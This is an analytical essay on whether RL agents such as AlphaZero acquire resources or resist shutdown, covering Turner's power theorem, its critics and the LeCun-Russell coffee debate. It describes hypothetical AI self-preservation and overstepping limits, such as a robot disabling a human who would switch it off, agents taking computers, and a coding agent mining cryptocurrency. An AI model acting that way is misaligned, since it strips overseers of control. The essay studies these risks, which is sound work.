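Suppose a chess program earns a reward of 1 for each win and wins each game with probability 0.5. It can give up one game and use the time to obtain a second computer. After that, it wins each game with probability 0.6. With $N$ games left, it expects $0.5N$ wins if it plays on and $0.6(N-1)$ if it gets the computer. It gains from the computer only if

$$0.6(N-1) > 0.5N, \quad \text{that is, if } N > 6.$$

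With six games left, the program would win three on average with or without the computer. With 100 left, it would win an average of 59.4 with the computer and 50 without it. The agents that fired at rivals in the apple games faced a similar trade-off, since firing took a moment away from picking but gave them a longer time alone with the scarce fruit.

If the games never end, the discount factor $\gamma$ takes the place of $N$. Suppose a win one game later counts $\gamma$ times as much as a win now. Playing on is then worth $0.5/(1-\gamma)$, and getting the computer is worth $0.6\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Getting the computer is better only if $\gamma$ is above 5/6, or about 0.83.

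That threshold is harder to pass than it may look, because RL usually discounts at every action, and a game of chess has many. If a game lasts 40 moves and the discount factor is 0.99 per move, a win one game later counts for only $0.99^{40}$, or about 0.67, so the program should keep playing instead of getting the computer. The computer becomes worthwhile once the factor per move exceeds about 0.9955. Designers may choose between 0.99 and 0.999 for unrelated reasons, but here the choice determines whether the program has a reason to get the computer.

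$N$ counts only the games that training scores together. AlphaZero's training scored each game separately, so its $N$ was 1. Even if AlphaZero had been able to obtain a computer, it would have had to give up the only game that counted. If designers treat a session of 100 games as one episode, the same computer becomes well worth giving up one game.

A smaller gain is also harder to detect in training. With seven games left, the computer raises the expected number of wins from 3.5 to 3.6, but luck typically changes the result by more than one win per session. The program would need roughly 1,300 sessions of each kind before the difference became statistically significant. With 100 games left, it would need only two or three of each.

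### Taking the action away

If the designers remove the action that obtains the computer, the program can only make chess moves. No value of $N$ or $\gamma$ will then bring the behaviour back, because training can select only among the policies that the action space allows, and all of them just play chess. Even if the designers offered a reward of 1,000 for a second computer, the program would never receive it, so training would have nothing to reinforce.

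AlphaZero was in roughly this position, so we can't tell from its record what it would have learned to do if it had had an action for getting more chips. A software fault like the one behind the five-in-a-row player's wins might let a program get them without such an action, but training can reinforce this only if the program happens to trigger the fault.

### Ten steps with twenty choices

Finally, restore the action, but put it at the end of a chain. To get the computer, the program must take ten exact steps, with twenty choices at each, and any mistake sends it back to the start. It receives no reward along the way. If it chooses at random, its chance of completing the chain on any one try is

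$$\frac{1}{20^{10}} \approx \frac{1}{10^{13}}.$$

At a thousand tries a second, the program would take about 325 years on average to succeed once. In a billion tries, its chance of ever succeeding is about 1 in 10,000. Training reinforces only what the program has done, so in practice it would never reinforce this behavior, even with 100 games left and a large gain available.

One lucky success wouldn't be enough either. Even if it doubled the chance of the correct choice at every step, from 5% to 10%, the program would still complete the chain only once in ten billion tries. Each failed attempt would also take time it could have spent winning games.

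The obstacle is much smaller if the designers reward each correct step, because the program can then learn the steps one at a time, in about twenty random tries each, or 200 in all. It is also smaller if the program starts with some relevant knowledge, for instance from human examples. A program that already chooses correctly 90% of the time at each step completes all ten steps in about 35% of its tries, so training has many successes to reinforce.

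A planner with an accurate model of the world can find a ten-step plan for getting the computer without first stumbling on it by chance. It can search five steps forward from its present situation and five steps back from the computer until the two searches meet. With twenty possibilities at each step, that means examining about $2 \times 20^5$, or 6.4 million, partial plans, which is easy for a modern computer. The planner can then compare getting the computer with continuing to play, and carry out the plan correctly the first time. This works only if its model includes the ten steps. AlphaZero also searched ahead, but its model contained only chess, so it couldn't find such a plan.

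| Setting | Program trained by trial and error | Planner with an accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 games left, computer one step away | Plays on | Plays on |
| 100 games left, computer one step away | Learns to get the computer | Gets the computer |
| 100 games left, no such action | Plays on | Plays on |
| 100 games left, computer ten steps away | Almost certainly plays on | Gets the computer |

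If a trained program keeps playing instead of acquiring a computer, an observer can't tell whether the program would have gained too little from the computer to justify giving up a game, had no action for acquiring it, or never found that action. More training might change the behaviour in the third case, and a longer episode might change it in the first.

### What holds for most goals

The chess program's goal is known, so its best choice can be calculated. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved several theorems, in the standard mathematical setting for RL, about what holds in general for agents whose goals are unknown.

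Suppose a robot in a corridor can switch itself off or settle permanently in one of three rooms. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the off state and the three rooms in 24 ways. The off state gets the highest reward in six of these and a room gets it in the other 18, so a robot that maximizes its long-run reward would stay on in three-quarters of the cases. With 99 rooms, it would stay on in 99% of them.

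The main theorem generalises this kind of counting. It assumes a finite number of states and actions, and an agent that always knows which state it is in. The next state depends only on the current state and the action, possibly with some randomness, and the reward depends only on the state. The agent's policy is optimal, meaning here that no other policy has a higher average reward over an endless run.

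Once such an agent has settled down, it spends some fixed fraction of its time in each state. Call these fractions a long-run pattern, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of patterns that the agent can reach from its starting state. The theorem has two conditions:

- Swapping some pairs of states turns every pattern in $D'$ into a pattern in $D$, so that $D$ contains a copy of $D'$.
- Every other reachable pattern that is the single best one for some reward function shares no states with the patterns in $D$ and $D'$.

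If both conditions hold, then

$$P(D) \ \ge_{\text{most}}\ P(D'),$$

where $P(D)$ is the probability that a pattern in $D$ is optimal, given some probability distribution over reward functions. To read the sign, start with any such distribution and reassign the rewards among the states in every possible way. At least as many of the resulting distributions make $D$ strictly more likely than $D'$ as the reverse. If $D$ also contains a pattern outside the copy that is the single best one for some reward function, the relation does not hold the other way round. In the example, $D$ is the three rooms and $D'$ is the off state.

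Turner and colleagues illustrate the result with Pac-Man, where ghosts chase the player through a maze. They keep the game's rules but discard its score. If a ghost is about to kill the player on the left, most ways of assigning rewards make it better to go right, because surviving keeps thousands of outcomes reachable other than the single final screen that follows death.

They define an agent's power in a state $s$ as its average ability to achieve a range of goals from there:

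$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

$V^*_R$ is the best discounted reward the agent can get under reward function $R$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over reward functions. The formula leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the power of an off state is 1/2, and the power of a state from which the agent can stay put or move freely to one neighbour is 2/3.

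More power in this sense isn't always worth pursuing. In one small environment that Turner and colleagues describe, the action that leads to more power (3/4 rather than 2/3) is optimal for only a third of randomly chosen goals.

The theorem is also about keeping options open, which is related to collecting computers or money but not the same. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that when $\gamma$ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. The main theorem can ignore a one-time loss, because a single lost game doesn't change an average over endless games. In the chess model, that loss makes the computer not worth getting with five games left.

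### From the best policy to a trained one

Turner and colleagues' theorem is about optimal policies, but they say that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments and that agents in most real tasks can't observe everything relevant. They still expect their main conclusions to carry over, but say they haven't proved that superintelligent agents will seek power.

In an appendix, they show how large the gap can be. Some set of numbers will win the lottery, so a policy of choosing those numbers exists, but it would be odd to say that a person buying a ticket has the power to win. They then imagine an agent with an astronomically large number of actions. On the left are two final states that are easy to reach. On the right are three, but two of them each require one particular action. An agent exploring at random will soon find both states on the left and the easy one on the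 right, but it will practically never find the other two.

An optimal agent can reach more final states by going right, but this agent has learned to reach more of them by going left. If the value of each final state is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent acting at random gets 1/2 on average. Once it has learned to reach the three easy states on the left, it can pick the best of them and get 3/4 on average. If it could reach all five on the right, it would get 5/6. So even an agent that tends to keep its options open may move away from the larger set, as the trained chess program does when the second computer is ten steps away.

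The theorem also gives equal weight to every way of reassigning rewards, whereas designers choose rewards to get the behaviour they want. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but say designers may still find it hard to specify a reward that doesn't favour harmful power-seeking. The theorem can't measure how hard this is, because it doesn't model training.

### Does an incentive predict behaviour?

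Omohundro's wording shifted from prediction to recommendation. In 2008 he wrote that without special precautions a chess robot "will try to acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety", and in 2013 that systems "will be motivated" to take what others own by trade, manipulation, theft, domination or murder. His one-sentence version of 2016 used "should" instead. In the chess model, saying that the agent should acquire resources requires only $N > 6$, while predicting that it will also requires that it have an action that acquires them and some way of finding that action.

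This probably wasn't a retreat, since he offered the 2016 sentences as short versions of the same drives. He also applied them to companies, insect hives and bacteria. Bacteria can't work out that food would help them, but they seek it because, among vast numbers of variants, those that found food survived and reproduced. Selection can therefore turn a "should" into a "will" without any reasoning by the organism, provided that useful variants appear often enough to be selected.

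In Thorstad's terms, the rise from 0.5 to 0.6 is an example of Goal Realization, and a program that gives up a game for the extra computer is an example of Goal Pursuit. Neither comes close to what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. This is the stronger claim behind the most alarming predictions, that many intelligent agents would pursue such things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

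Thorstad makes three objections to using the theorem of Turner and colleagues to support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. One is that the theorem mainly concerns avoiding shutdown. Avoiding shutdown would explain why people might fail to stop an AI that was already seeking control, but not why the AI would seek control. Power in the theorem's sense is an ability to achieve goals, and an agent could want it in order to save the whales.

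In his next objection, designers replace the robot's off state with Dreamland, an imaginary network of many harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the robot can never leave once it enters. If Dreamland has 97 states and there are still three rooms, the counting argument implies that 97% of goals will send the robot to Dreamland. If that were right, adding harmless states would be an easy way to make AI safe. One could reply that the robot would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but then one can no longer claim that having more states makes a destination more attractive.

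Thorstad's remaining objection is that reassigning an agent's values doesn't tell us what the agent will do. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't show he came close to being one, because his upbringing shaped his values. He expects training to shape an AI's values too.

These are good objections to predicting behaviour by counting goals, but they do little to weaken the chess example, because there the designers get exactly the goal they chose, winning games. With 100 games left, that goal still favours the second computer. Thorstad has to answer that a capable AI would have other values as well. As evidence, he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused his suggestion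 of infecting everyone with tumours to speed up research. The refusal shows that a model can identify a terrible plan, but because the situation was imaginary, it is weak evidence of what an agent would do after long training for results.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow examines whether it would be rational for an agent with randomly chosen desires to pursue resources. In one example, an AI wants only to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible. It would be irrational for the AI to stop and gather resources, because that would delay the milk.

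He proves that if an agent's desires are random in a certain sense, then in any one-off choice it is exactly as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse. With three or more acts, a slight bias can appear towards acts that leave less to chance. The value of an act with many possible outcomes is an average of their values, which tends to be middling, while an act with only one possible outcome is more likely to be either the best or the worst option. In his example with three acts, the probabilities of choosing each are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

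Gallow also finds biases towards keeping one's desires and towards acts that allow more choices later, but none towards acquiring resources as such. The bias towards having more choices may conflict with the bias towards leaving less to chance, and in an online discussion of his draft, Gallow said he had no idea which would be stronger in one such case. *The Veto Variable* (2026) interprets his results as biases rather than guarantees, and treats the size of the biases as an open question.

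His result depends on the assumption that learning how much an agent values one possible world tells us nothing about how much it values any other. This is false for a chess program. Two worlds in which it wins 60 games are equally good by its standards, however else they differ, and both are better than a world in which it wins 50. Most goals that anyone would train an agent to pursue have a similar structure, and resources are useful because of it.

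Some defenders told Gallow that a superintelligence would have to give up so little to get resources that they would be worth pursuing. He replied that giving something up counts against a plan only if the agent doesn't want to give it up, so the claim assumes something about the agent's desires. The chess model suggests a partial answer, because getting the computer means losing a game, which matters to the program given the goal it already has. If a more capable program could get the computer in half the time, it would lose only half a game, and the computer would be worthwhile with more than three games left instead of more than six.

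Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it means to promote a goal. Getting the second computer reduces the program's chance of winning the next game to zero but raises its expected total number of wins. Whether that promotes the program's goal depends on whether the goal is to win the next game or to win as many games as possible.

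Tarsney gives the best formal reply to the sceptics. He drops the assumption that the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards and allows any preferences over final outcomes. Suppose a gain in power lets an agent shift the chances of outcomes further in every direction. Then any agent that maximises expected utility and isn't indifferent to everything will prefer to have that power, and will run at least a small risk to get it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power come close to giving an agent this kind of power, though he concedes that the comparison is heavily idealised.

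Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so which choice an agent prefers depends on its goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One form of power lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that wants only one of the four does better with the second form, which gives it that outcome half the time instead of a third. An agent that only wants to avoid one does better with the first, which lets it avoid that outcome every time instead of five times in six. We therefore can't predict which form an agent will seek without knowing something about its goals.

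This difficulty almost disappears when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, which would let it bring about nearly any outcome it wanted. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power should worry people. However, he doesn't claim to have shown that real AI systems' goals will be anything like random, and he thinks we may learn little from the argument about agents in a world where even the most powerful can't get close to absolute power.

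He also considers agents that dislike seeking power for its own sake. If we know nothing about an agent, he says, we have no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it. But designers can train an aversion in. Suppose they make the chess program dislike taking a computer without permission as much as it dislikes losing ten wins. With 100 games left, the program leaves the computer alone, because taking it would bring only 9.4 extra wins. With 1,000 games left, taking it would bring 99.4 extra wins, so the program takes it despite the aversion.

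## Were these agents ever the kind the predictions were about?

The chess program that takes a second computer despite its aversion has information that the computer exists and a way to get it, and AlphaZero had neither. Whether AlphaZero's harmless record counts against the early predictions depends on which machines the writers had in mind, so it makes sense to start with what they wrote before AlphaZero existed.

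### What the writers said about scope

Omohundro began his 2008 talk with a claim about "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system", which he said included "all the systems we have discussed at this conference". Those systems used neural networks, theorem provers, genetic algorithms and other designs. He told the audience he didn't care which design a machine used or what its goal was.

His claim could mean that the systems of 2008 already had the drives he went on to describe, or that the same designs would acquire those drives after somebody made them much more powerful. Later in the talk he discusses actions that "these systems will take once they get sufficiently powerful", which supports the second reading. He also defines an intelligent system as one that pursues its goal by "taking actions in the world", and he expects it to develop the drives through learning and self-improvement.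 AlphaZero learned, but it couldn't rewrite the program that trained it.

Omohundro's chess example came from a joke in the previous talk. The roboticist Ron Arkin, speaking on the ethics of military robots, had ended by suggesting that some listeners might wish he were discussing chess machines. Omohundro, who had ten minutes, replied that even chess robots could be harmful. A chess player illustrates his point about harmless goals better than a weapon does. But the example was also confusing, because a computer had beaten the world chess champion eleven years earlier, and a listener could easily think he was describing programs that people already owned.

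Bostrom's more careful version applies to agents "as long as they possess a sufficient level of intelligence", and by intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning in general. He also warns against reading too much into simple machines, as when someone complains that a vending machine is taking a long time to think about their hot chocolate. In 2001, Yudkowsky had similarly limited his subject to AIs that had "advanced to the point of making real-world plans in pursuit of goals" and anything more advanced.

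All three therefore limited their claims in a way that seems to exclude a program that knows only chess. Omohundro, whose example was a chess robot, used the wording that is easiest to read broadly.

### Harmless mistakes in the laboratory

In 2001, Yudkowsky said he expected harmless laboratory blunders to come before anything like the Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe. That seems to make the game-playing agents more relevant. A critic could say that researchers trained a great many agents between 2013 and 2018 and none is known to have seized a computer, so the problem can't be serious.

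But Yudkowsky said this about only one of his two design errors, the one in which the AI has good goals overall but doesn't look far enough ahead. He compared it to putting on your shoes before your socks. An AI should make fewer such mistakes as it becomes more intelligent, so they should be most common in the weak, early versions that people test in laboratories.

An AI whose only final goal is the proof is different, because greater intelligence wouldn't correct that goal. Its early versions might look safe because they were too weak to do harm. Omohundro's chess robot illustrates this error, and Yudkowsky didn't say that laboratories would give any warning of it.

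Laboratories did see a harmless example of it anyway, in the boat that circled a lagoon for points.

He later disowned the work as a whole, without mentioning laboratories. On his homepage, he told readers to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. In *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, an online discussion of the 2001 work, a contributor called it obsolete and said that *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* had largely replaced it, also without mentioning laboratories.

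Given his later views, though, the remark is not very reassuring. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he argues that failing on the first really dangerous attempt is fatal, and he sees no way for humanity to limit itself to safe, weak systems. Researchers could see a hundred harmless mistakes, fix every one, and still fail on that attempt.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, one of the best-known sceptics, expected a similar sequence of warnings. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017), he argued that less intelligent and less belligerent machines would come long before evil superintelligences, with merely grumpy machines before those and annoying ones earlier still. People would adjust the machines and their own surroundings along the way, so any difficulties wouldn't be sudden.

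This is plausible if bad behaviour increases gradually with ability, but the increase may not be gradual. In the chess model, a program gains from getting a second computer only if more than six games remain. A researcher who lengthened the sessions from two games to four and then to six would see no change and might conclude that length made no difference, even though the program would get the second computer at 100 games.

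### AlphaZero and the chess robot

The caveats in the predictions suggest six conditions that an agent should meet before anyone expects it to take real resources. Omohundro's imaginary robot meets all six, partly because he designed the example that way.

| Condition | Omohundro's robot | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Its goal concerns the world beyond the game | Yes, it wants as many future wins as possible | No, training scored only the result on the board |
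| It has a model of that world, including its own hardware | Yes, it knows that people can unplug it | No, it has only the rules and positions of the game |
| It has actions that reach that world | Yes, it can break into other machines | No, it can only make legal moves |
| Its horizon is long enough for resources to pay off | Yes, it cares about all its future games | Partly, because its horizon ends with the game |
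| More resources would help it | Yes | Yes, it plays better with more thinking time |
| Nothing in its goal or training counts against taking them | Yes | Yes, though it never had the chance to take any |

AlphaZero fully meets two of the six, and partly meets a third.

AlphaZero trained on the result of each game, which was a feature of the final position. The entry about its goal is therefore fair, though it may seem harsh given that AlphaZero won real matches against a real opponent. If an engineer had switched the training computers off for a week and then resumed from the same point, no reward would have changed. Omohundro's robot would have lost a week of games, so it has a reason to care about being switched off.

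It is harder to judge whether AlphaZero's planning horizon was long enough to fit the predictions. In a game lasting several hours, an extra computer chip obtained at move five could still help at move forty. AlphaZero's sacrifices show that it could give up pieces for a later benefit within a single game, but its objective gave it no reason to build up anything for the next game.

Adding a missing condition might not be enough. If the engineers let AlphaZero spend a turn renting another processor, its search would treat that as a wasted turn, because it works out what follows each move from the rules of chess, which don't cover processors. Training might still favour the action if the program did better in games where it rented one. That would be a habit like the one in the apple game, and it wouldn't require the program to represent what a processor is.

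The Atari agents fail the same three conditions. GenProg's programs could access real files, but nothing suggests they had any model of the computer they ran on.

*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”*, a 2018 piece from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, criticizes Omohundro's example of a chess program and reaches much the same conclusion. It argues that people define a chess program's search space, the set of possibilities it considers, and that the program's goal has no meaning outside that space. However much computing power it gets, the program can't pursue winning outside the game, because "winning" applies only to chess positions.

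The author expects the reply that somebody could widen the search space, and says that this assumes what it is meant to prove. People who teach chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants shouldn't be surprised when it kills its opponent.

This is right about AlphaZero, and it explains why the three failures in the table occur together. They all follow from the decision to define the problem as chess. But the claim that nothing outside the game is possible "by definition" is too strong. The five-in-a-row player had a goal confined to the board and made only legal moves, yet those moves crashed its opponents.

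With its drone example, "Responsible Intelligent Systems" also concedes most of what the narrow reading requires, because it accepts that a chess player with actions beyond chess could be expected to find the tactics that Omohundro describes. Whether that begs the question depends on what Omohundro meant, and his definition included actions in the world from the beginning. The paper's remaining doubt is whether any program could handle a completely general search space, which would be infinite in many ways. But a chess robot would need only chess and a workable knowledge of computers and money.

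Brooks also thought people credited chess programs with too much. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, Brooks (2015) pointed out that a chess program doesn't know it is outsmarting a person, or even that it is playing something called chess. People see a good performance and assume the wider competence that a human player would have. His statement that every chess program relied on brute-force search was soon out of date, because AlphaZero learned to judge positions. His main point still applies, because a program can learn to judge positions without knowing what a chess match is. In 2017 he made the same complaint about AlphaGo, adding that it couldn't cope with a small change in the rules.

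Brooks meant this as a reason not to fear AI. It is also a reason not to treat chess programs as a test of those fears, because a program that doesn't know it is playing a game can hardly work out that a bigger computer would help it win.

### Was the narrow reading an afterthought?

A critic might suspect that the defenders changed their story. They made a startling claim about a chess robot, and explained that they had meant something far more powerful only after the great chess programs turned out to be harmless. If so, they would be protecting the claim by excluding any agent that didn't behave as predicted.

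The predictions were restricted to certain kinds of AI before these agents appeared. Yudkowsky's restriction to AIs that make real-world plans dates from 2001, Omohundro's "sufficiently powerful" from 2008 and Bostrom's "sufficient level of intelligence" from 2012. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaZero was first described in December 2017.

MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (January 2015) was even more explicit. It answered Brooks and the philosopher John Searle, who had both dismissed Bostrom's worries, and complained that critics were confusing existing AI techniques with the general-purpose AI Bostrom was writing about: "Nobody's asking whether a conspiracy of roombas and chatterbots could take over the world." (A Roomba is a robot vacuum cleaner.) It also quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who expected any "sufficiently capable" system to want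 computational resources. A note added that improving existing techniques would probably be part of building a general AI, but that the eventual methods might look quite different.

The critic can still reasonably object to the word "sufficiently", because none of these writers said how powerful a system had to be. AlphaZero was better at chess than any human or earlier program, and a reader could fairly ask what more power a chess robot would need. One answer is that Bostrom's definition concerns reasoning in general, and AlphaZero could reason only about board games. But the definition describes the kind of ability required without setting a threshold for how much is enough.

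Brooks objected to this vagueness in 2017. People often told him that he didn't understand how powerful general AI would be, and he replied that this wasn't an argument. He imagined showing an iPhone to Isaac Newton, who might suppose that it would work forever, as a prism does, or that it could turn lead into gold. Brooks concluded that claims about such "magical" machines can never be refuted, because people don't know what the machines can't do. MIT Technology Review quotes no experiment that could settle such a disagreement.

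The six conditions answer part of this objection. AlphaZero's list of possible moves doesn't include renting a computer, and anyone can check that before watching it play, so it is legitimate to exclude AlphaZero on those grounds. Defenders who do so must also accept that an agent that meets all six conditions and repeatedly leaves useful resources alone would count against them.

The condition most open to abuse is that nothing in the goal or training counts against taking resources. Omohundro made an exception for drives that something explicitly counteracts, so if a capable agent behaves well, a defender of the prediction can always say that its training must have counteracted them. For a fair test, the defender should name the safeguard in advance, such as a penalty for unauthorised purchases, and predict what the agent would do without it. Researchers could then train the agent with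 and without the safeguard and compare the two versions.

### How much the absence counts

Let $B$ be the hypothesis that the predictions hold on the broad reading, and $N$ the hypothesis that they hold only on the narrow one. Let $A$ be the absence of any game-playing agent known to have taken outside resources. The standard rule for updating beliefs is

$$\frac{P(B \mid A)}{P(N \mid A)} = \frac{P(B)}{P(N)} \times \frac{P(A \mid B)}{P(A \mid N)}.$$

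The last fraction measures how strongly the absence counts as evidence. Under $N$, nobody expects a game-playing agent to take a computer, so $P(A \mid N)$ is about 1 and the fraction depends mainly on what $B$ led people to expect. The last column of the table is for someone who initially thought $B$ and $N$ equally likely.

| Chance of seeing the behaviour if $B$ is true | Strength of the absence against $B$ | Belief in $B$ afterwards |
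|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 to 1 | 4.8% |
| 50% | 2 to 1 | 33% |
| 10% | 1.1 to 1 | 47% |
| 2% | 1.02 to 1 | 49.5% |

If the broad hypothesis really gave a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour, its absence nearly refutes that hypothesis. If both hypotheses led people to expect no such behaviour, its absence is barely evidence for either one over the other.

Someone might have said 95% if they took one passage in Omohundro's talk very literally and expected AlphaZero to find a way out of chess. In that passage, a designer puts operating-system barriers around a machine's code to stop it from improving itself, and Omohundro says that an intelligent machine would treat any barrier as a problem to solve. A program can do that only if its model includes the barrier, and AlphaZero's model didn't. Anyone who accepts that a program can't acquire a computer without some action that leads to one has reason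 to choose a figure near the bottom of the table.

AlphaZero also adds little new evidence. Read literally, as a claim about the chess programs people have built, Omohundro's "it will try to steal resources" is false, but it was already false in 2008, when everybody at the conference knew that chess programs didn't break into other machines. He more likely meant a different kind of chess player and chose his example carelessly.

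More agents would make the case noticeably stronger only if they were independent. If 50 kinds of agent each had an independent 2% chance of showing the behaviour under the broad hypothesis, the chance that none did would be $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%, so the absence would count 2.7 to 1 against that hypothesis. But most of these agents left computers alone for the same reason, that they had no action for getting one, so 50 of them tell us little more than one does.

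Gaps in the published record also weaken the evidence. If the broad hypothesis gave a 95% chance of an incident, but an incident had only a 60% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing nothing would be $1 - 0.95 \times 0.6 = 0.43$. The 20 to 1 ratio in the table would then fall to about 2.3 to 1.

Defenders of the predictions can't claim support from the fact that game-playing agents didn't seize resources, either. On the narrow reading, AlphaZero would leave other computers alone, but someone who thinks no AI will ever seek resources for itself would have expected the same.

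### Fetching the coffee

The most direct public argument about whether the predictions applied to existing AI took place on Facebook in 2019. Yann LeCun, who worked on AI at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had just published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American. They argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate because the two went together in our evolution. Intelligence helps an animal survive, as horns do, but neither creates a wish to rule others. Orangutans, for example, are intelligent but live mostly alone. AI systems never went through natural selection, so on this view they have no survival instinct unless somebody builds one in.

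The usual reply is that the predictions did not rely on an instinct. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the exchange that followed, in which Russell gave a very simple example. A robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human may switch it off before it succeeds, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell said that the robot's best policy is to press the button, however small the chance of being switched off, and that this requires no hatred or desire for power.

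The arithmetic is simple. If the coffee is worth 1 and the human stops the robot with probability $p$, leaving the human alone is worth $1 - p$ and pressing the button is worth 1. But this assumes that the button costs nothing. If pressing it delays the coffee by one step, and the robot discounts by $\gamma$ per step, pressing is worth only $\gamma$. The robot should then press only if

$$p > 1 - \gamma.$$

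With $\gamma = 0.99$, it leaves the human alone unless the chance of interference is above 1%.

Zador made a similar objection informally. He asked why switching off the human would be the best solution when other people might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. If retaliation stops the coffee with probability $r$ and there is no delay, pressing makes coffee more likely only when $r$ is less than $p$. Russell answered that he had been describing the problem as he defined it. He was correct about that problem, and Zador was correct that real problems involve more people. Their disagreement resembles the earlier one about whether robbing a bank would pay.

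LeCun's main replies were about how people design machines. He said that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to protect itself, and that only very stupid people would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. He compared doing so to building cars without brakes. He added that if a machine did go wrong, people could change its objective or use a second machine built to stop it.

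LeCun, who worked at Facebook, had mentioned that the company stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell's best answer was that it stopped because clicks were the wrong objective, which clever people had nevertheless put into a system connected to billions of users. LeCun saw the same story as people noticing side effects and correcting them. Both descriptions fit, and which one seems more important depends on how much damage a system could do before anyone corrected it. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not.

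The experiments with games are slight evidence against the essay in Scientific American. The apple-gathering agent learned to guard a territory without having an instinct to do so. But the programs that took processing time from their neighbours ran in Tierra, where success meant reproducing. Selection for survival may well make such behaviour more common, even if the behaviour can arise without it.

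Towards the end of the exchange, Russell took the broadest position of any defender on which systems the argument covers. He said that the concern applied to any system that optimises a fixed, known objective, including "pretty much all present-day AI systems". He was asking what would happen if people kept the same basic design and made it better at achieving its objective, not predicting that all existing systems would misbehave. He thought that people could see the danger without knowing how the improved version would work.

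LeCun replied that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous. Developers trained each one in advance on some objective, and it then carried out its task without referring to that objective, so it could not depart from what it had learned. This describes the Atari agents well but AlphaZero less well, because AlphaZero searched for a good move each time it played. LeCun allowed for such systems. He said that researchers had plenty of machines that could devise new strategies for an objective, but only in games and simple simulations, because their learning methods were much too inefficient for the real world.

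By 2019 LeCun, a leading sceptic, and Russell, a leading defender, agreed on more than their tone suggests. Neither thought that a game-playing program was about to seize a computer, and Russell's prediction applied to machines that LeCun said nobody yet knew how to build. Alex Turner, who had worked on the theorem about optimal policies and power, often agreed with Russell and Bengio, but he complained in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that nobody had identified what they should be arguing about. He said they needed to specify a task environment that represents the real world, state what objectives they thought an agent might have there, and then estimate how likely it was that seeking power would be optimal, or that training would produce it. AlphaZero's behaviour can't be used to make that estimate, because it only ever acted in board games.

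## What happens when an agent can reach real computers and money?

AlphaZero had no way to rent a processor and no model of what a processor was. If that is why it didn't take over other people's computers, agents with both the access and the knowledge should behave differently.

### Web browsers in 2016 and 2017

Researchers began giving agents some access to computers before AlphaZero existed. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) is a collection of about a thousand games and browser tasks in which an agent sees the screen and operates a virtual keyboard and mouse, as a person would. In principle, the same set-up would let an agent type commands into a terminal or shop online.

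OpenAI's agents were mostly learning to use buttons, lists and sliders. The company built 80 simple browser tasks, from clicking a particular button to answering a message in a simulated email program. In a more realistic task, the agent had to search for a flight. OpenAI used a recording of a travel site for this, partly to avoid booking lots of real flights. OpenAI hoped that later agents would do jobs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people earn small sums for online work.

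In *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) presented the browser tasks as a platform for agents that work on the internet. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality* quotes their conclusion that the gap between agents and humans remained large.

It is easy to see why trial and error worked badly on websites. A Universe screen has 1,024 by 768 pixels, or 786,432 in all. A button of 50 by 20 pixels covers 1,000 of them, so a random click hits it about once in 786 tries. If a purchase takes five such clicks in the right order, and a wrong click means starting again, the chance of success is

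$$\frac{1}{786^5} \approx \frac{1}{3 \times 10^{14}}.$$

The chess program that needed ten exact steps to get a second computer faced the same obstacle. OpenAI found that RL agents struggled to explore some of the browser tasks but could solve them by copying human demonstrations. In the video game Pong, where every rally provides practice, an agent scored 17 out of a possible 21 after an hour of training, while humans playing at the same high speed scored −11.

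These agents had some access to the outside world but almost no knowledge of it, because OpenAI usually trained them from scratch. Later developers started with a language model, which has learned from huge amounts of text what a server costs and what a bank account is for. According to The Decoder, Casey Chu, who worked on OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, told an interviewer that its computer-using part was codenamed "World of Bits 2".

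### The coding agent that mined cryptocurrency

The technical report *Let It Flow* (2025) describes ROME, an open-source coding agent that writes programs, runs commands and responds to the results. A joint team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba built it on Qwen3, an Alibaba language model. ROME completed 24.7% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, so it was far more competent than the agents in Universe.

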